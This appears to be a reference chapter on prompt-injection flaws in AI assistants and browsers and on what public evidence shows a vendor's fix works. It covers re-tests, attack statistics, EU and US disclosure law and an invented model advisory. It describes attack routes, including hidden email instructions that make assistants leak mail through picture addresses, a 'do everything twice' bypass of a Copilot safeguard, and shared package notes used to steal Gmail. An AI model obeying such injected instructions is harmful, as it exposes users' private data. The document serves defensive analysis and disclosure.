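Claude's tool for opening web pages had a similar problem. Willison had admired its protection against data theft, but in 2026 he reported that Ayush Paul had found a flaw in the design.

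### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Resending the original email tests a fix against only one attack, which the vendor has already seen. In their work on ZombieAgent, Radware's researchers instead started from the new rule and looked for something it allowed. Security researchers call an attacker who does this "adaptive."

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) re-tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. The developers' own evaluations had found attack success rates close to zero for most of them. Those evaluations typically used a fixed set of attacks, or automated attacks that took no account of the particular defence. The new study adapted its attacks to each defence, using several kinds of automated search and human testers who could revise their attempts after seeing the results. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the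 12 defences.

So a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do. The study tested published defences, not repairs to particular products, so it doesn't show that 90% of vendors' repairs fail. An adaptive attacker may also need many failed attempts before one succeeds, so the study's success rate isn't the chance that a single hostile email works.

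As with Copilot, an attacker can make those failed attempts in private. Zenity set up two Google accounts, one for the attacker and one for the victim, and revised its calendar invitation until it worked reliably with many different user requests. If a real attacker did the same, a vendor that looked only at the victim's account would see one attempt.

Some vendors test their own products against adaptive attackers. Anthropic compared a newer version of Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude operate the browser, with its launch version. It tested four models without added safeguards, with the old safeguards and with the improved ones. Its attacker tried and combined many techniques already known to work. Anthropic reports significant progress, but it designed the attacker, ran the test and published the result itself.

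The three conditions separate what the model does from what the extension adds. If most of the improvement comes from the extension's safeguards, people who use the same model in another company's product may not get it. An improvement that comes mostly from the model may carry over to other products, but it could change with the next release.

Anthropic describes its attacker as "Best-of-N". In general, this means that the attacker makes N attempts and keeps the best one, so a success rate from such a test depends heavily on N. Suppose each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

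1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 0.18 for 10 attempts, and

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.87 for 100.

Three vendors with equally resistant products could therefore publish rates of 2%, 18% and 87%. Before comparing them, a reader needs to know how many attempts the attacker had, whether it could learn from failures, and who ran the test.

### What an average can't show

Even a well-designed test gives only an average over many attacks. For example, a vendor might test its assistant on 200 hostile emails and find that 40 work before an update and two work afterwards. The success rate has fallen from 20% to 1%, a real improvement, but if the stranger's email to Anna is one of the two, it may still work every time. The rate would also be 1% if her flaw were fixed and a different one remained.

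An average can also fail to show a successful repair. A test that counts only how often the model obeys hostile text won't show that the vendor has closed the picture route. Readers can evaluate a claim about one reported flaw only if the vendor publishes separate results for that attack and its variants.

If a new model obeys far fewer injected instructions across many situations, an attacker who loses one route will probably find it harder to exploit another. A re-test of a single flaw can't show this, so averages are more useful for predicting how well later attacks will work.

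### Why the cases give no failure rate

The table lists the dated re-tests of Comet, ChatGPT and Opera Neon for which the finder reported a result.

| Flaw | Remedy tested | Tester and date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, hidden text in web pages | First fix, 27 July 2025 | Brave, 28 July 2025 | Incomplete |
| Comet, hidden text in web pages | Fix in place by mid-August | Brave, 13 August 2025 | Appeared to hold |
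| Comet, hidden text in web pages | Fix in place after publication | Brave, after 20 August 2025 | Not fully mitigated |
| ChatGPT, ShadowLeak | Fix of early August 2025 | Radware, by September 2025 | Reported attack stopped |
| ChatGPT, ZombieAgent | Ban on changing addresses | Radware, 26 September 2025 | New attack worked |
| Opera Neon, hidden text in web pages | Fix of 20 October 2025 | Brave, 21 October 2025 | Appeared to hold |
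| Comet, local files | First patch, 23 January 2026 | Zenity, 27 January 2026 | Bypassed |
| Comet, local files | Second patch, 11 February 2026 | Zenity, 13 February 2026 | Held |

Four of the eight re-tests found a problem, but this doesn't mean that half of all fixes fail, because several rows concern the same flaw and failures are much more likely to become public. Radware's finding that ShadowLeak no longer worked got one sentence in a press report, while the new attack it found to get around the remedy got a name, a long write-up and a webinar. Radware sells protection for AI agents and Brave makes a competing browser, so both have a commercial reason to publicise a rival's or vendor's failure.

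A made-up example shows how much this can distort the picture. Suppose vendors fix 100 flaws and finders re-test them all. Ten fixes fail and 90 hold. If finders publish eight of the ten failures but only nine of the 90 successes, the public sees 17 results, of which

8 / 17 = 47%

are failures. The true rate is 10%.

Published re-tests can also undercount failed fixes, because some finders collect a bounty and never test again, and others find a failure but have agreed to keep quiet. The vendor may learn of the failure from them, fix the flaw a second time and announce only the final version. Brave's timeline for a flaw it found in Fellou, another AI browser, lists only the report in August 2025 and publication in October, so readers can't tell whether Fellou fixed it. Aonan Guan expected that rewording his attack would defeat Anthropic's fix for Comment and Control, but he hadn't attempted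 a full bypass, so his prediction doesn't establish whether the fix works.

Public catalogues of testing are incomplete too. The 2025 AI Agent Index found no third-party testing of Comet. In February 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits published an outside audit, *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), in which it mapped how the assistant's tools could move private data between the user's computer and Perplexity's servers. An empty entry in the index could therefore mean that nobody had tested the product or that nobody had published the results.

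Neither *The Attacker Moves Second* nor Anthropic's comparison measures how often vendors' fixes fail, because neither started from a list of those fixes. To measure that, researchers would need every fix from a given period, including those that neither vendors nor finders announced, or a random sample of them. Bounty platforms such as Bugcrowd and HackerOne hold many of the reports, but researchers would need the vendors' permission to use them. For hosted services, they would also have to start testing before the fixes, to measure how often each attack worked without them.

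Testers would also have to define failure in advance. OpenAI's repair of ShadowLeak succeeded if a fix fails only when the reported attack still works, but it failed within two months if a variant that steals the same data from the same mailbox also counts. The broader definition is closer to what customers care about, but it makes the failure rate depend on how long testers keep looking.

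## What standards and laws require vendors to publish

The main standards and laws don't require vendors to publish every fix along with their test results, which would let researchers measure how often fixes fail. The European Union has gone furthest. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report some flaws to the authorities, and from 11 December 2027 they will have to publish information about flaws they have fixed. Whether these duties cover an AI assistant depends largely on whether its users install anything.

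### The ISO standards

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, publish two joint standards on vulnerabilities. ISO/IEC 29147 covers disclosure, which is how a vendor receives reports and publishes advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 covers handling, which is what the vendor does internally between receiving a report and publishing an advisory. Both apply to services as well as products, so they cover hosted assistants. Neither is binding, and ISO/IEC (2020) addresses the disclosure standard to vendors "who choose to practice vulnerability disclosure". ISO and IEC confirmed the current edition of the disclosure standard in 2024 and have since marked it for revision (ISO/IEC, 2018). It costs 179 Swiss francs, so few customers will compare an advisory with it.

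The standard's contents page lists 16 elements of an advisory: identifiers, date and time, title, overview, affected products, intended audience, localization, description, impact, severity, remediation, references, credit, contact information, revision history and terms of use. Microsoft's EchoLeak advisory covers most of these elements, although its description is a single sentence. The list has no element for a vendor's tests of its remedy or its search for past attacks.

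ISO/IEC defines a remediation as a change made "to remove or mitigate a vulnerability". The "remediation" element of an advisory can therefore describe either a fix or a mitigation.

The definition of a vulnerability is more helpful to customers because it covers behaviour that violates "an implicit or explicit security policy". Anthropic had not explicitly promised that its review tool would resist attacks like Comment and Control, but a project's owner could reasonably expect a security tool not to expose the project's keys to a stranger. On that reading, the flaw was a vulnerability, and a vendor that followed the standard would have had reason to publish an advisory.

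In the "verification" phase of ISO/IEC 30111, the vendor verifies the finder's report, not the fix. ISO/IEC (2020) places this phase before the vendor develops a remedy. PlaxidityX's *ISO/IEC 30111:2013 Information Technology*, a summary of the previous edition, lists the phase's steps as initial investigation, root cause analysis, further investigation and prioritisation. Testing the remedy is also part of handling, so it is an internal task.

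### What "fixed" means to a computer

A large company can't have someone read every advisory and compare it with thousands of programs, so vendors also publish advisories that software can read. The usual format is the Common Security Advisory Framework, or CSAF, which puts products, vulnerabilities and remedies into standard fields.

In November 2024, Microsoft began publishing CSAF files for all its CVEs. It, also continued to publish on its website and in CVRF, an older format it had used since 2004. Since the files cover all of Microsoft's CVEs, customers should be able to get one for each Copilot flaw. The new format doesn't add information, so where Microsoft describes a flaw in one stock sentence, the customer's software receives that same sentence.

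A VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement gives a product one of four statuses for a particular vulnerability: "not affected", "affected", "fixed" or "under investigation". Vendors can make these statements in CSAF files or some other formats. One purpose is to spare customers false alarms, for example when a program contains a faulty component but never runs the faulty part.

In a VEX statement, "fixed" is a claim that the named product version contains a fix. The supplier usually makes this claim, though others can issue VEX statements too. Under CSAF's rules for VEX, an author who declares a product "not affected" must give a reason, such as the absence of the vulnerable code, and one who declares it "affected" must say what customers should do. Declaring it "fixed" requires no further information. A digital signature can show that the file came from the vendor, but not that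 the repaired version has withstood an attack.

For a hosted assistant with no visible version number, "fixed" refers to whatever version the vendor was running when it wrote the file. If a new model later undoes the fix, the file will be wrong until the vendor notices and corrects it.

CSAF does improve on the CVSS remedy codes by having a separate category for mitigations, though the vendor still picks the category.

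### Which assistants the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), applies to "products with digital elements", which are hardware and software products and any remote data processing they need to work. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the law distinguishes these products from services that are merely provided remotely.

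On 27 July 2026, the European Commission published guidance on which software counts as a product under the Cyber Resilience Act. The guidance is non-binding, but authorities are expected to use it to interpret the Act consistently, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* gives the guidance's main examples. A downloaded phone app or a browser extension is a product, but a web application that people use only through a browser is not, unless it supports the functionality of a product.

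According to Schutzwerk's *The new CRA guidance in practice*, a vendor's servers count as part of a product if the processing happens at a distance, the product could not perform one of its functions without that processing, and the manufacturer developed the software or was responsible for its development. The function can be a minor one.

Under this test, many hosted assistants are probably covered. ChatGPT's phone app can't answer a question without OpenAI's servers, and the Copilot features in the desktop version of Word depend on Microsoft's. A flaw on those servers would then count as a flaw in the installed product. If a company offered its assistant only as a website, the same flaw would fall outside the Act.

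The third condition leaves another gap. A small company's coding agent may send requests to a model that another company built and runs. Cloud services developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility are not part of the product, so the small company would be responsible for its own program but probably not for the model.

For purely online services, the European Union's text refers to a separate law, the NIS2 directive, which covers cloud providers of medium size and above. NIS2 requires these providers to report significant incidents, but a flaw that nobody has exploited doesn't count as an incident.

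### Reports to the authorities

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report "actively exploited" vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, including those in products that were on the market before the Act. They report through an online platform to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and normally also to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| Report | Deadline | Contents for an exploited vulnerability |
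|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | That someone is exploiting the flaw, and where the product is available, if known |
| Notification | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | The general nature of the flaw and the exploit, measures taken, and measures users can take |
| Final report | 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available | Description, severity, impact, details of the remedy and any information about the attacker |

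For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification.

The duty depends on whether a vulnerability is "actively exploited". ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines this as having reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability in a system without its owner's permission. Researchers' attacks on their own test accounts don't meet that definition. If only their finders ever used EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak, vendors would not have had to report any of them as actively exploited, even if the duty had existed at the time.

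The entry "Exploited: No" in a Microsoft advisory therefore now matters legally. A manufacturer has to report exploitation it becomes aware of, and one that keeps few logs of what its assistant read and sent will detect less of it. From December 2027, the Act will also require products to record relevant internal activity, including access to data, where the manufacturer's risk assessment calls for it. These records should make data thefts easier to find, although users will be able to switch the recording off.

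Another paragraph of the same article helps customers most. A manufacturer that learns of an exploited vulnerability must inform the affected users and, where appropriate, all users, and tell them about any steps they can take. If the manufacturer is too slow, the CSIRT may inform them instead. Anna's employer could then learn that someone had exploited the flaw, even though none of the Copilot advisories would have included advice to check for exploitation.

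*Vulnerability Coordination* (2024) singles out the rules on exploited vulnerabilities as a new mandate for coordination. The reports that manufacturers submit to the EU's platform are kept confidential and stay largely among officials. CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, the nearest US equivalent, is public. A CSIRT can also delay passing a report to its counterparts in other countries. The European Commission gives three possible grounds for delay: the nature of the information, a receiving team's inability to keep it confidential, and a platform that is compromised or out of service.

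The Act allows anyone to report a vulnerability voluntarily, whether or not someone has exploited it, but finders can't use the platform to do this yet. ENISA plans to add this function later and meanwhile sends finders to the national CSIRTs.

### Publication from December 2027

Once a security update is available, an annex to the Act will require manufacturers to describe the fixed vulnerability publicly, identify the affected product, state the impact and severity, and help users remedy the flaw. Manufacturers may wait until users have had a chance to install the update if publishing sooner would do more harm than good.

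This goes further than the CVE rules, under which the vendor often decides whether a flaw in its own service deserves a record. It would also rule out the kind of silence that followed Comment and Control, at least for an installed tool that the vendor had fixed. But the annex doesn't require the date of the report, the attack's success rate or any test of the fix. A vendor could also argue that the phrase "information disclosure" counts as a description.

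The wording fits prompt injection poorly. The duty begins when a security update is "made available", and a vendor that quietly changes a filter on its own server might argue that it has made nothing available to users. The duty also applies only to "fixed" vulnerabilities. GitHub called the weakness in Copilot Agent a known limitation and announced no fix, so on that view it would have had nothing to publish.

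Products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 come under the publication duty only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them after that date. Ordinary updates usually don't count. According to Addleshaw Goddard, even a security update can count if it creates risks that the original risk assessment didn't foresee, for example by changing how data flows or adding interfaces that outsiders can reach. An assistant that gained a code interpreter or access to the user's mailbox might well qualify. Vendors often add such features, so most popular assistants would probably come under the duty fairly soon.

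Manufacturers will also have to test their products regularly. Under the guidance, they must keep reviewing whether newly discovered vulnerabilities mean the tests need updating. A vendor that still tested with only the original EchoLeak email after ReLeak would have trouble meeting that standard. National regulators can demand the documentation needed to show that a product complies, which could include test records, but the public has no such right.

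### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) has its own reporting duty, for "serious incidents". An incident or malfunction is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

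A security flaw is therefore reportable only if it has certain consequences. The theft of a supplier's price from Anna's mailbox would probably not qualify, but the theft of thousands of medical letters might, because EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right.

The duty in Article 73 also covers only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A general assistant that summarises mail isn't normally one. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, providers will generally have 15 days to report an incident to a national authority, but only 10 days after a death and two days after a disruption of critical infrastructure.

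Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model. It's unclear whether a much smaller event would count, such as an email that tricks an assistant into leaking one customer's data.

In neither case does the Act make the reports public, and authorities that receive them have to protect confidential business information.

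### The United States and the United Kingdom

Neither the US nor the UK has a general law that requires vendors to publicly disclose flaws in AI assistants. The guide that CISA and its partners issued in July 2026 is advice, and the UK government's 2025 code of practice on the cyber security of AI is voluntary. Under the UK code, developers should publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which helps people who find flaws report them but doesn't inform customers about particular flaws.

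Some American rules apply after serious harm. A rule the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 requires listed companies to publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. A theft from a few customers of a company as large as Microsoft might not be material. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but the term covers events such as deaths, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers. Those reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries.

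### Two invented flaws

Suppose Anna's assistant runs only in a browser, and a researcher shows that a stranger's email can make it leak a price. The vendor blocks the leak through pictures. Under the EU rules described here, the vendor doesn't have to tell anyone, now or after December 2027. It can still choose to publish a CVE record.

Now suppose a criminal had already used the flaw to steal from several customers. If the incident is significant under NIS2, the vendor must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. It may also have to notify customers. Data protection law could also require it to notify Anna's employer, but only if the thief took personal data. A price agreed between two companies isn't personal data, though the emails about it probably contain some.

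The other flaw is in a coding agent that developers install. A bug report from a stranger makes the agent read a file containing the project's keys and send them out. At 9 a.m. on Monday 2 November 2026, the maker receives reliable evidence that someone has stolen keys this way. The maker's early warning is due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and its notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If it releases a repaired version on 12 November, its final report is due by 26 November. It must also inform the affected developers, who can then replace their keys.

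| | Browser-only assistant | Installed coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Only a researcher has used the flaw, late 2026 | No duty to tell anyone | No duty to tell anyone |
| A criminal has used it, late 2026 | Authorities, if the incident is significant; possibly customers | CSIRT, ENISA and affected users |
| What the public must learn, late 2026 | Normally nothing | Normally nothing |
| What the public must learn under the 2027 duty | Normally nothing | Description, affected product, impact, severity and how to remedy the flaw |
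| Test results the public must receive | None | None |

If the maker of Anna's assistant added a phone app that relied on the same servers, the assistant would probably move to the right-hand column, even for customers who kept using the browser.

### Notification and evidence

The final report on an exploited vulnerability must include details of the security update or other corrective measure, but the Act doesn't list test results among the report's minimum contents. Even regulators would therefore have to ask for evidence that the fix works.

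The Act gives officials only limited ways to share what they know. A CSIRT may inform the public about a severe incident, or require the manufacturer to do so, when public awareness is necessary or disclosure is otherwise in the public interest. ENISA adds vulnerabilities that are already public to the EU's database once a remedy exists, but only after contacting the manufacturer and agreeing on whether and when to add them. ENISA's reports on trends, due every two years, go to a group of national authorities and needn't identify individual flaws.

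The maker of the coding agent could therefore meet every deadline in November 2026 without its customers being able to tell whether the fix blocks all access to the key file or only the command that the thief used. The authorities would know that the maker had released a fix, but they might not know how much it blocks.

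## What counts as adequate public evidence of a fix

How much evidence a fix needs depends on what the vendor claims it does. After Microsoft patched all three ReLeak routes, the researchers who found them still said that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Their complaint is that emails can still steer Copilot, and even conclusive evidence that the patches work wouldn't address it.

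### Four claims

A vendor that announces a fix may mean any of four things.

| Claim | Least evidence that would support it | Who can supply it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reported attack no longer works | Counts of successes before and after the change, with the same text and set-up, and enough failures to make luck unlikely | The finder, or anyone who has the finder's material | One success on an account that has the change |
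| The route it used is closed | The rule, the products it covers, and direct tests of it | The vendor for the rule; finders, customers and laboratories for the tests | One request that gets through by that route |
| This class of attack succeeds at or below a stated rate | A definition of the class, how testers produced the attacks, how many attempts they had, and the counts | An independent laboratory or an auditor | A repeat test with too many successes for the stated rate |
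| Nobody was harmed before the change | The dates and logs searched, and proof that the search can find a known attack | The vendor or an auditor; customers for their own logs | One victim |

No standard sets out these claims together, and their combination here is this reference's own. The requirement to state a failure rate comes from *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a mathematical study of how attackers and defenders respond to each other. Willison (2025) distinguished the reported attack from its class when he described EchoLeak as a variant of a known kind of theft. The direct tests follow Zenity's work on Comet, and the log search builds on the advice in *EchoLeak* about what organisations should record.

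Evidence for one claim often does nothing for another. For example, no test run after the change can show what happened before it.

### The reported attack

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* recommends that testers record the criterion they used to judge the result, along with the usual details of each trial.

The criterion for a successful attack is easy to overlook. Suppose a vendor counts an attack as successful whenever the picture's address appears in the answer, and gets 30 successes in 50 attempts. After its update, it counts only answers that contain a complete customer record, and gets four in 50. The rate falls from 60% to 8%, perhaps without any change in what the assistant does. A vendor can't produce this kind of improvement, even by accident, if it sets one criterion in advance and publishes it.

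Evidence for a fix should be judged by how many people repeated the test, because websites that repeat the vendor's claim add nothing to it. The Cloud Security Alliance republished Varonis's account of SearchLeak, including its statement that Microsoft had remediated the flaw. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national response team, reported in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* that Microsoft had put a fix in place on its servers. A customer who finds the claim in four places may still have only Microsoft's word for it.

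### The route

Evidence that a route is closed can be simpler, as with a ChatGPT flaw that Check Point Research disclosed in September 2026. ChatGPT runs each user's code in a container, an environment isolated from other users' containers. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, the containers had no direct internet access and got their software packages from a shared internal service. That service let a container attach notes to a package, and other accounts' containers could read those notes.

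An attacker could therefore leave instructions in the notes and collect stolen data there. The victim's agent still had to receive a prompt or a shared conversation telling it to check the notes. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT fetched email from the victim's Gmail account and sent it to the attacker's session while answering the victim normally.

The researchers confirmed the gap by writing a note from one account and reading it from another. Repeating that test a few times would be enough to check a fix, since the service either returns the note or doesn't. OpenAI told Check Point that it had taken that service out of use. This is a far better statement than "fully mitigated" because it identifies the component and what happened to it. But ChatGPT presumably still gets packages from somewhere, so a tester would want to know whether the replacement also lets one account leave notes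 for another.

A vendor also has to say which products a fix covers. In January 2026, Microsoft addressed Reprompt, an attack that put instructions in the query part of a link to the consumer version of Copilot. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reported that enterprise customers were unaffected. By June, another attack, SearchLeak, was known to use the same part of a link to get into the enterprise version. If a notice had named the consumer product and stated that nobody had tested the others, enterprise customers would have known to check their own version.

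Reprompt also shows how a shallow test can miss a flaw. Copilot had a safeguard against leaking data, but it applied only to the first request, so the attacker told Copilot to do everything twice. A tester who checked only first requests could have run thousands of trials and seen the safeguard work every time.

### The class

Some vendors will want to claim more, for example that data theft by email now succeeds at most 1% of the time. One success doesn't refute this, because some attempts are expected to succeed at a 1% rate. If an outsider makes 100 independent attempts at that rate, the chance of two or more successes is 26%, so two successes are very weak evidence against the claim. The chance of four or more is less than 2%, so four successes are good reason to doubt the figure, provided that the attacks belong to the class the vendor defined.

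The definition has to cover the product as well as the attacks. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) criticise testers for focusing on the model and neglecting the system around it. A rate measured on the model alone leaves out the filters, tools and permissions that determine whether a customer's data leaks.

Vendors change their models so often that any published rate will soon be out of date. That is a reason to date the figure and repeat the test rather than publish nothing. With no figure, customers are worse off because they have to assume that the protection they read about in June still exists in December.

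*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* proposes a way to check that updates preserve earlier fixes. The vendor keeps two lists, one of hostile texts and one of harmless ones. After every update, the input filter must block everything on the hostile list and nothing on the harmless list. Each newly accepted attack is added permanently to the hostile list, so a later update can't undo an earlier fix unnoticed. The harmless list prevents the vendor from passing by blocking everything. The researchers built a small version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, using attacks from garak, a public tool for testing language models.

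The check covers only the texts on the lists, so it doesn't cover a reworded email. The paper acknowledges that protecting against a whole family of attacks would require specifying the family and making an argument that covers all of it. The lists are therefore much stronger evidence about the reported attacks than about a class of attacks.

Continued testing does help with attacks that nobody has listed yet, though the effect depends on the vendor keeping it up. Let q be the chance that one round of testing finds a particular working attack and leads to a lasting repair. The chance that the attack survives n rounds is then

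(1 − q)ⁿ.

If q stays at 5%, the attack's chance of surviving 60 rounds is 0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046, so it has probably gone by then. But if the vendor cuts back and halves q after every round, the chances of repair in each round add up to only 10%, and the attack has about a 90% chance of surviving however long the testing continues. The paper proves more generally that if these chances add up without limit, the vendor eventually repairs the attack with probability 1. The result assumes that repairs work and last, which is what customers want evidence of.

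### Past harm

A vendor that searches its logs and finds no sign of exploitation has to show that the search could have detected it. The vendor can check this with the finder's own tests, which are real attacks at known times. A search that finds all of them can detect at least that version of the attack. If it misses them, the lack of other results is not evidence that the flaw went unexploited.

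The search can't cover a period for which logs no longer exist, so the vendor should preserve them on the day the report arrives. If logs expire after 90 days, each day of delay loses the oldest remaining day of logs. A vendor that has lost part of the record can still make a useful statement, such as "no sign of exploitation since 22 May", and explain why it can't go back further.

Even when a vendor fixes a hosted service itself, Anna's employer needs dates to decide whether to disconnect the assistant from its contract folder or save its own network logs before they expire. The advisory can reasonably omit update instructions, because customers have nothing to install.

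### What a notice should contain

The four claims lead to seven items that a public notice should include:

- **Identifier:** a CVE number or another that everyone can cite.
- **Affected product and dates:** every version or app affected, when the flaw appeared, when the vendor learned of it, and when the change reached the last server.
- **Type of change:** whether the vendor applied a fixed rule or only changed the odds, and at which point in the attack.
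- **Tests:** what testers tried, how often, and how many attempts worked before and after.
- **Who repeated the tests:** names, dates and who paid.
- **Known limits:** what still works, and what nobody tested.
- **Basis for any statement about exploitation:** which logs the vendor searched, for which period, and how.

The identifier, product and dates come from ordinary advisories, and the test details are based on what Longpre and colleagues found developers need to reproduce a flaw. For the type of change, *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) usefully separates controls that make it harder for an attacker to influence the assistant, controls that restrict what an influenced assistant can do, and controls that detect that it has misbehaved. In the paper's example, an assistant handles security alerts, and the repair might combine labels on outside text, fewer tool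 permissions, and human approval before the assistant marks an alert as less severe. If a notice called all this "a patch", customers would not know which part protects them.

Here is a notice for the flaw in Anna's assistant. The company, people and figures are invented. The notice includes a description and advice for customers, as any good advisory should.

| Field | Text of the notice |
|---|---|
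| Identifier | CVE-0000-00000 (placeholder) |
| Affected product and dates | Tarnbrook Mail Assistant in the browser, on iPhone and on Android, for all accounts. The flaw existed from 3 March 2026. Tarnbrook received the report on 20 August, and the change reached the last server on 14 September at 16:20 UTC. |
| Description | An email from any sender could contain hidden instructions. When the user asked for a summary, the assistant could put text from other emails into a picture's address, and the user's device sent it to the attacker. The user did not have to open the email. |
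| Type of change | Fixed rule: answers can show pictures only from Tarnbrook's own store, which does not fetch outside addresses. Tarnbrook also retrained its input filter, which makes attacks less likely to work but does not rule them out. |
| Tests | Reported email: an invented price reached the test server in 31 of 50 attempts before the change and 0 of 300 after it, on 30 accounts over ten days. Direct requests for outside pictures: 0 of 36 loaded (12 formats in three apps). Hidden instructions: the assistant obeyed in 34 of 50 attempts before and 22 of 50 after. |
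| Who repeated the tests | Ines Lindqvist, who found the flaw, repeated the email test on 18 September (0 of 60). Eastholm Laboratory, paid by Tarnbrook, repeated the picture requests on 21 September (0 of 36). |
| Known limits | An email can still change what a summary says, including prices. Links can still carry data if the user clicks on them. Nobody tested calendar invitations. The counts apply to the model in use from 14 to 24 September. Tarnbrook will repeat the tests when it changes the model. |
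| Exploitation | Tarnbrook preserved its logs of picture addresses in answers on 20 August. They go back to 22 May. A search for addresses containing mail text found all 43 from the finder's tests and no others. No logs exist for 3 March to 21 May, so Tarnbrook cannot say whether anyone used the flaw then. |
| Advice | No update is needed. Customers with network logs from before 22 May can search them for picture requests with unusually long addresses. |

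The most informative figure in the notice is also the least flattering. The assistant still obeys hidden instructions in 22 of 50 attempts, so the fix must depend mostly on the new rule on pictures. The notice also shows that Tarnbrook's evidence supports its claims about the reported email and the picture route, that Tarnbrook makes no claim about the whole class, and that it doesn't know what happened in the first eleven weeks.

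### Does this help attackers?

The notice contains no attack text, but it tells attackers that links still work and that hidden instructions often succeed. The *Defensive Sufficiency* model offers a way to think about the trade-off. A defender finds flaws before anyone uses them at a rate m and repairs exploited ones at a rate μ. The attacker gains v for each unit of time that an exploit works, finds flaws at a rate r per unit of effort and pays c for each unit. If the attacker chooses the most profitable amount of effort, *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* gives the chance of a compromise as

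1 − √(mμ / θ), where θ = vr / c,

or zero once mμ reaches θ. With the paper's starting values, m and μ are 1 and θ is 4, so the chance is 50%. Suppose a publication makes attackers twice as productive. Then θ rises to 8, and the chance becomes

1 − √(1 / 8) = 65%.

If the same publication also helps the vendor, customers and other researchers find flaws twice as fast, m rises to 2:

1 − √(2 / 8) = 50%.

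The gain and the loss cancel out. If publicity also makes the vendor repair exploited flaws twice as fast, the chance falls to 29%. The starting values are illustrative and nobody has measured how much publication changes any of these rates, so the model can't prove that openness is better overall. It does show that the benefits and harms of publishing should be compared separately for each piece of information. For example, a working prompt saves an attacker a lot of effort without helping most customers. Customers with logs to search would find the date on which a flaw appeared very useful, and it is of almost no use to an attacker.

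The limits of the testing are the hardest item to justify publishing, because "nobody tested calendar invitations" gives attackers a hint. But any competent attacker would try calendar invitations anyway, and a vendor that doesn't want to disclose that gap can test them first.

### Can small vendors afford it?

A small company may not have the staff to run hundreds of trials, but at three minutes each, it can run 50 before the change and 50 after in five hours. If the attack originally worked in half of the attempts, that is far more testing than the company needs to show that the reported attack has stopped. Direct tests of a fixed rule take even less time. If the company has no logs or hasn't tested something, it can say so with almost no effort.

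A small vendor should usually not make claims about a whole class of attacks, because measuring credibly how often such attacks still succeed takes many attacks, testers who adapt to the fix, and probably outside help. A vendor that rents its model from a larger company can't promise how the next model will behave, but it can name the model it tested.

A more serious worry for vendors of any size is that buyers may choose a competitor that claims "fully mitigated" over a vendor that candidly reports "22 of 50". No single vendor has much reason to be the first to disclose such results, so large customers would have to ask every supplier for the same items before signing a contract.

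### What was public in five cases

The table applies the scheme to the cases in earlier sections. Comet appears twice because outsiders tested two of its flaws and published very different amounts of evidence.

| Case | Reported attack stopped | Route closed | Rate for the class | No earlier harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Public: Microsoft's statement and an uncertain date. Missing: counts, re-test | Public: a second-hand account of changes to links and pictures. Missing: what happened to the Teams relay | Missing | Public: "Exploited: No". Missing: logs and dates searched |
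| SearchLeak | Public: statements by Microsoft and Varonis. Missing: counts, re-test | Public: the three weaknesses. Missing: which one Microsoft repaired | Missing | Public: "Exploited: No". Missing: logs and dates searched |
| Comment and Control | Public: two vendors' changes, as the finder described them. Missing: counts, re-test, any change by GitHub | Public: one blocked command. Missing: a rule that covers other ways to the same keys | Missing | Missing |
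| ReLeak | Public: three patch dates. Missing: counts, re-test | Public: the three exit routes. Missing: what Microsoft changed in each | Missing | Public: the finder knew of no affected customers. Missing: logs and dates searched |
| Comet, hidden text | Public: three dated re-tests by Brave. Missing: counts, and which text worked in the last one | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Comet, local files | Public: Zenity's re-tests of both patches. Missing: counts | Public: the rule, its first gap and the second patch. Missing: which other forms of address anyone tried | Missing | Missing |

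Comet's local-file fix is the only one with nearly adequate public evidence for any claim, because Perplexity let Zenity check a specific rule and Zenity published what it found. Cato's ReLeak disclosure provides almost everything except the evidence needed to judge the repair. Customers can learn from it how the data left and when each patch came, but not whether Bing can still fetch an address that Copilot writes.

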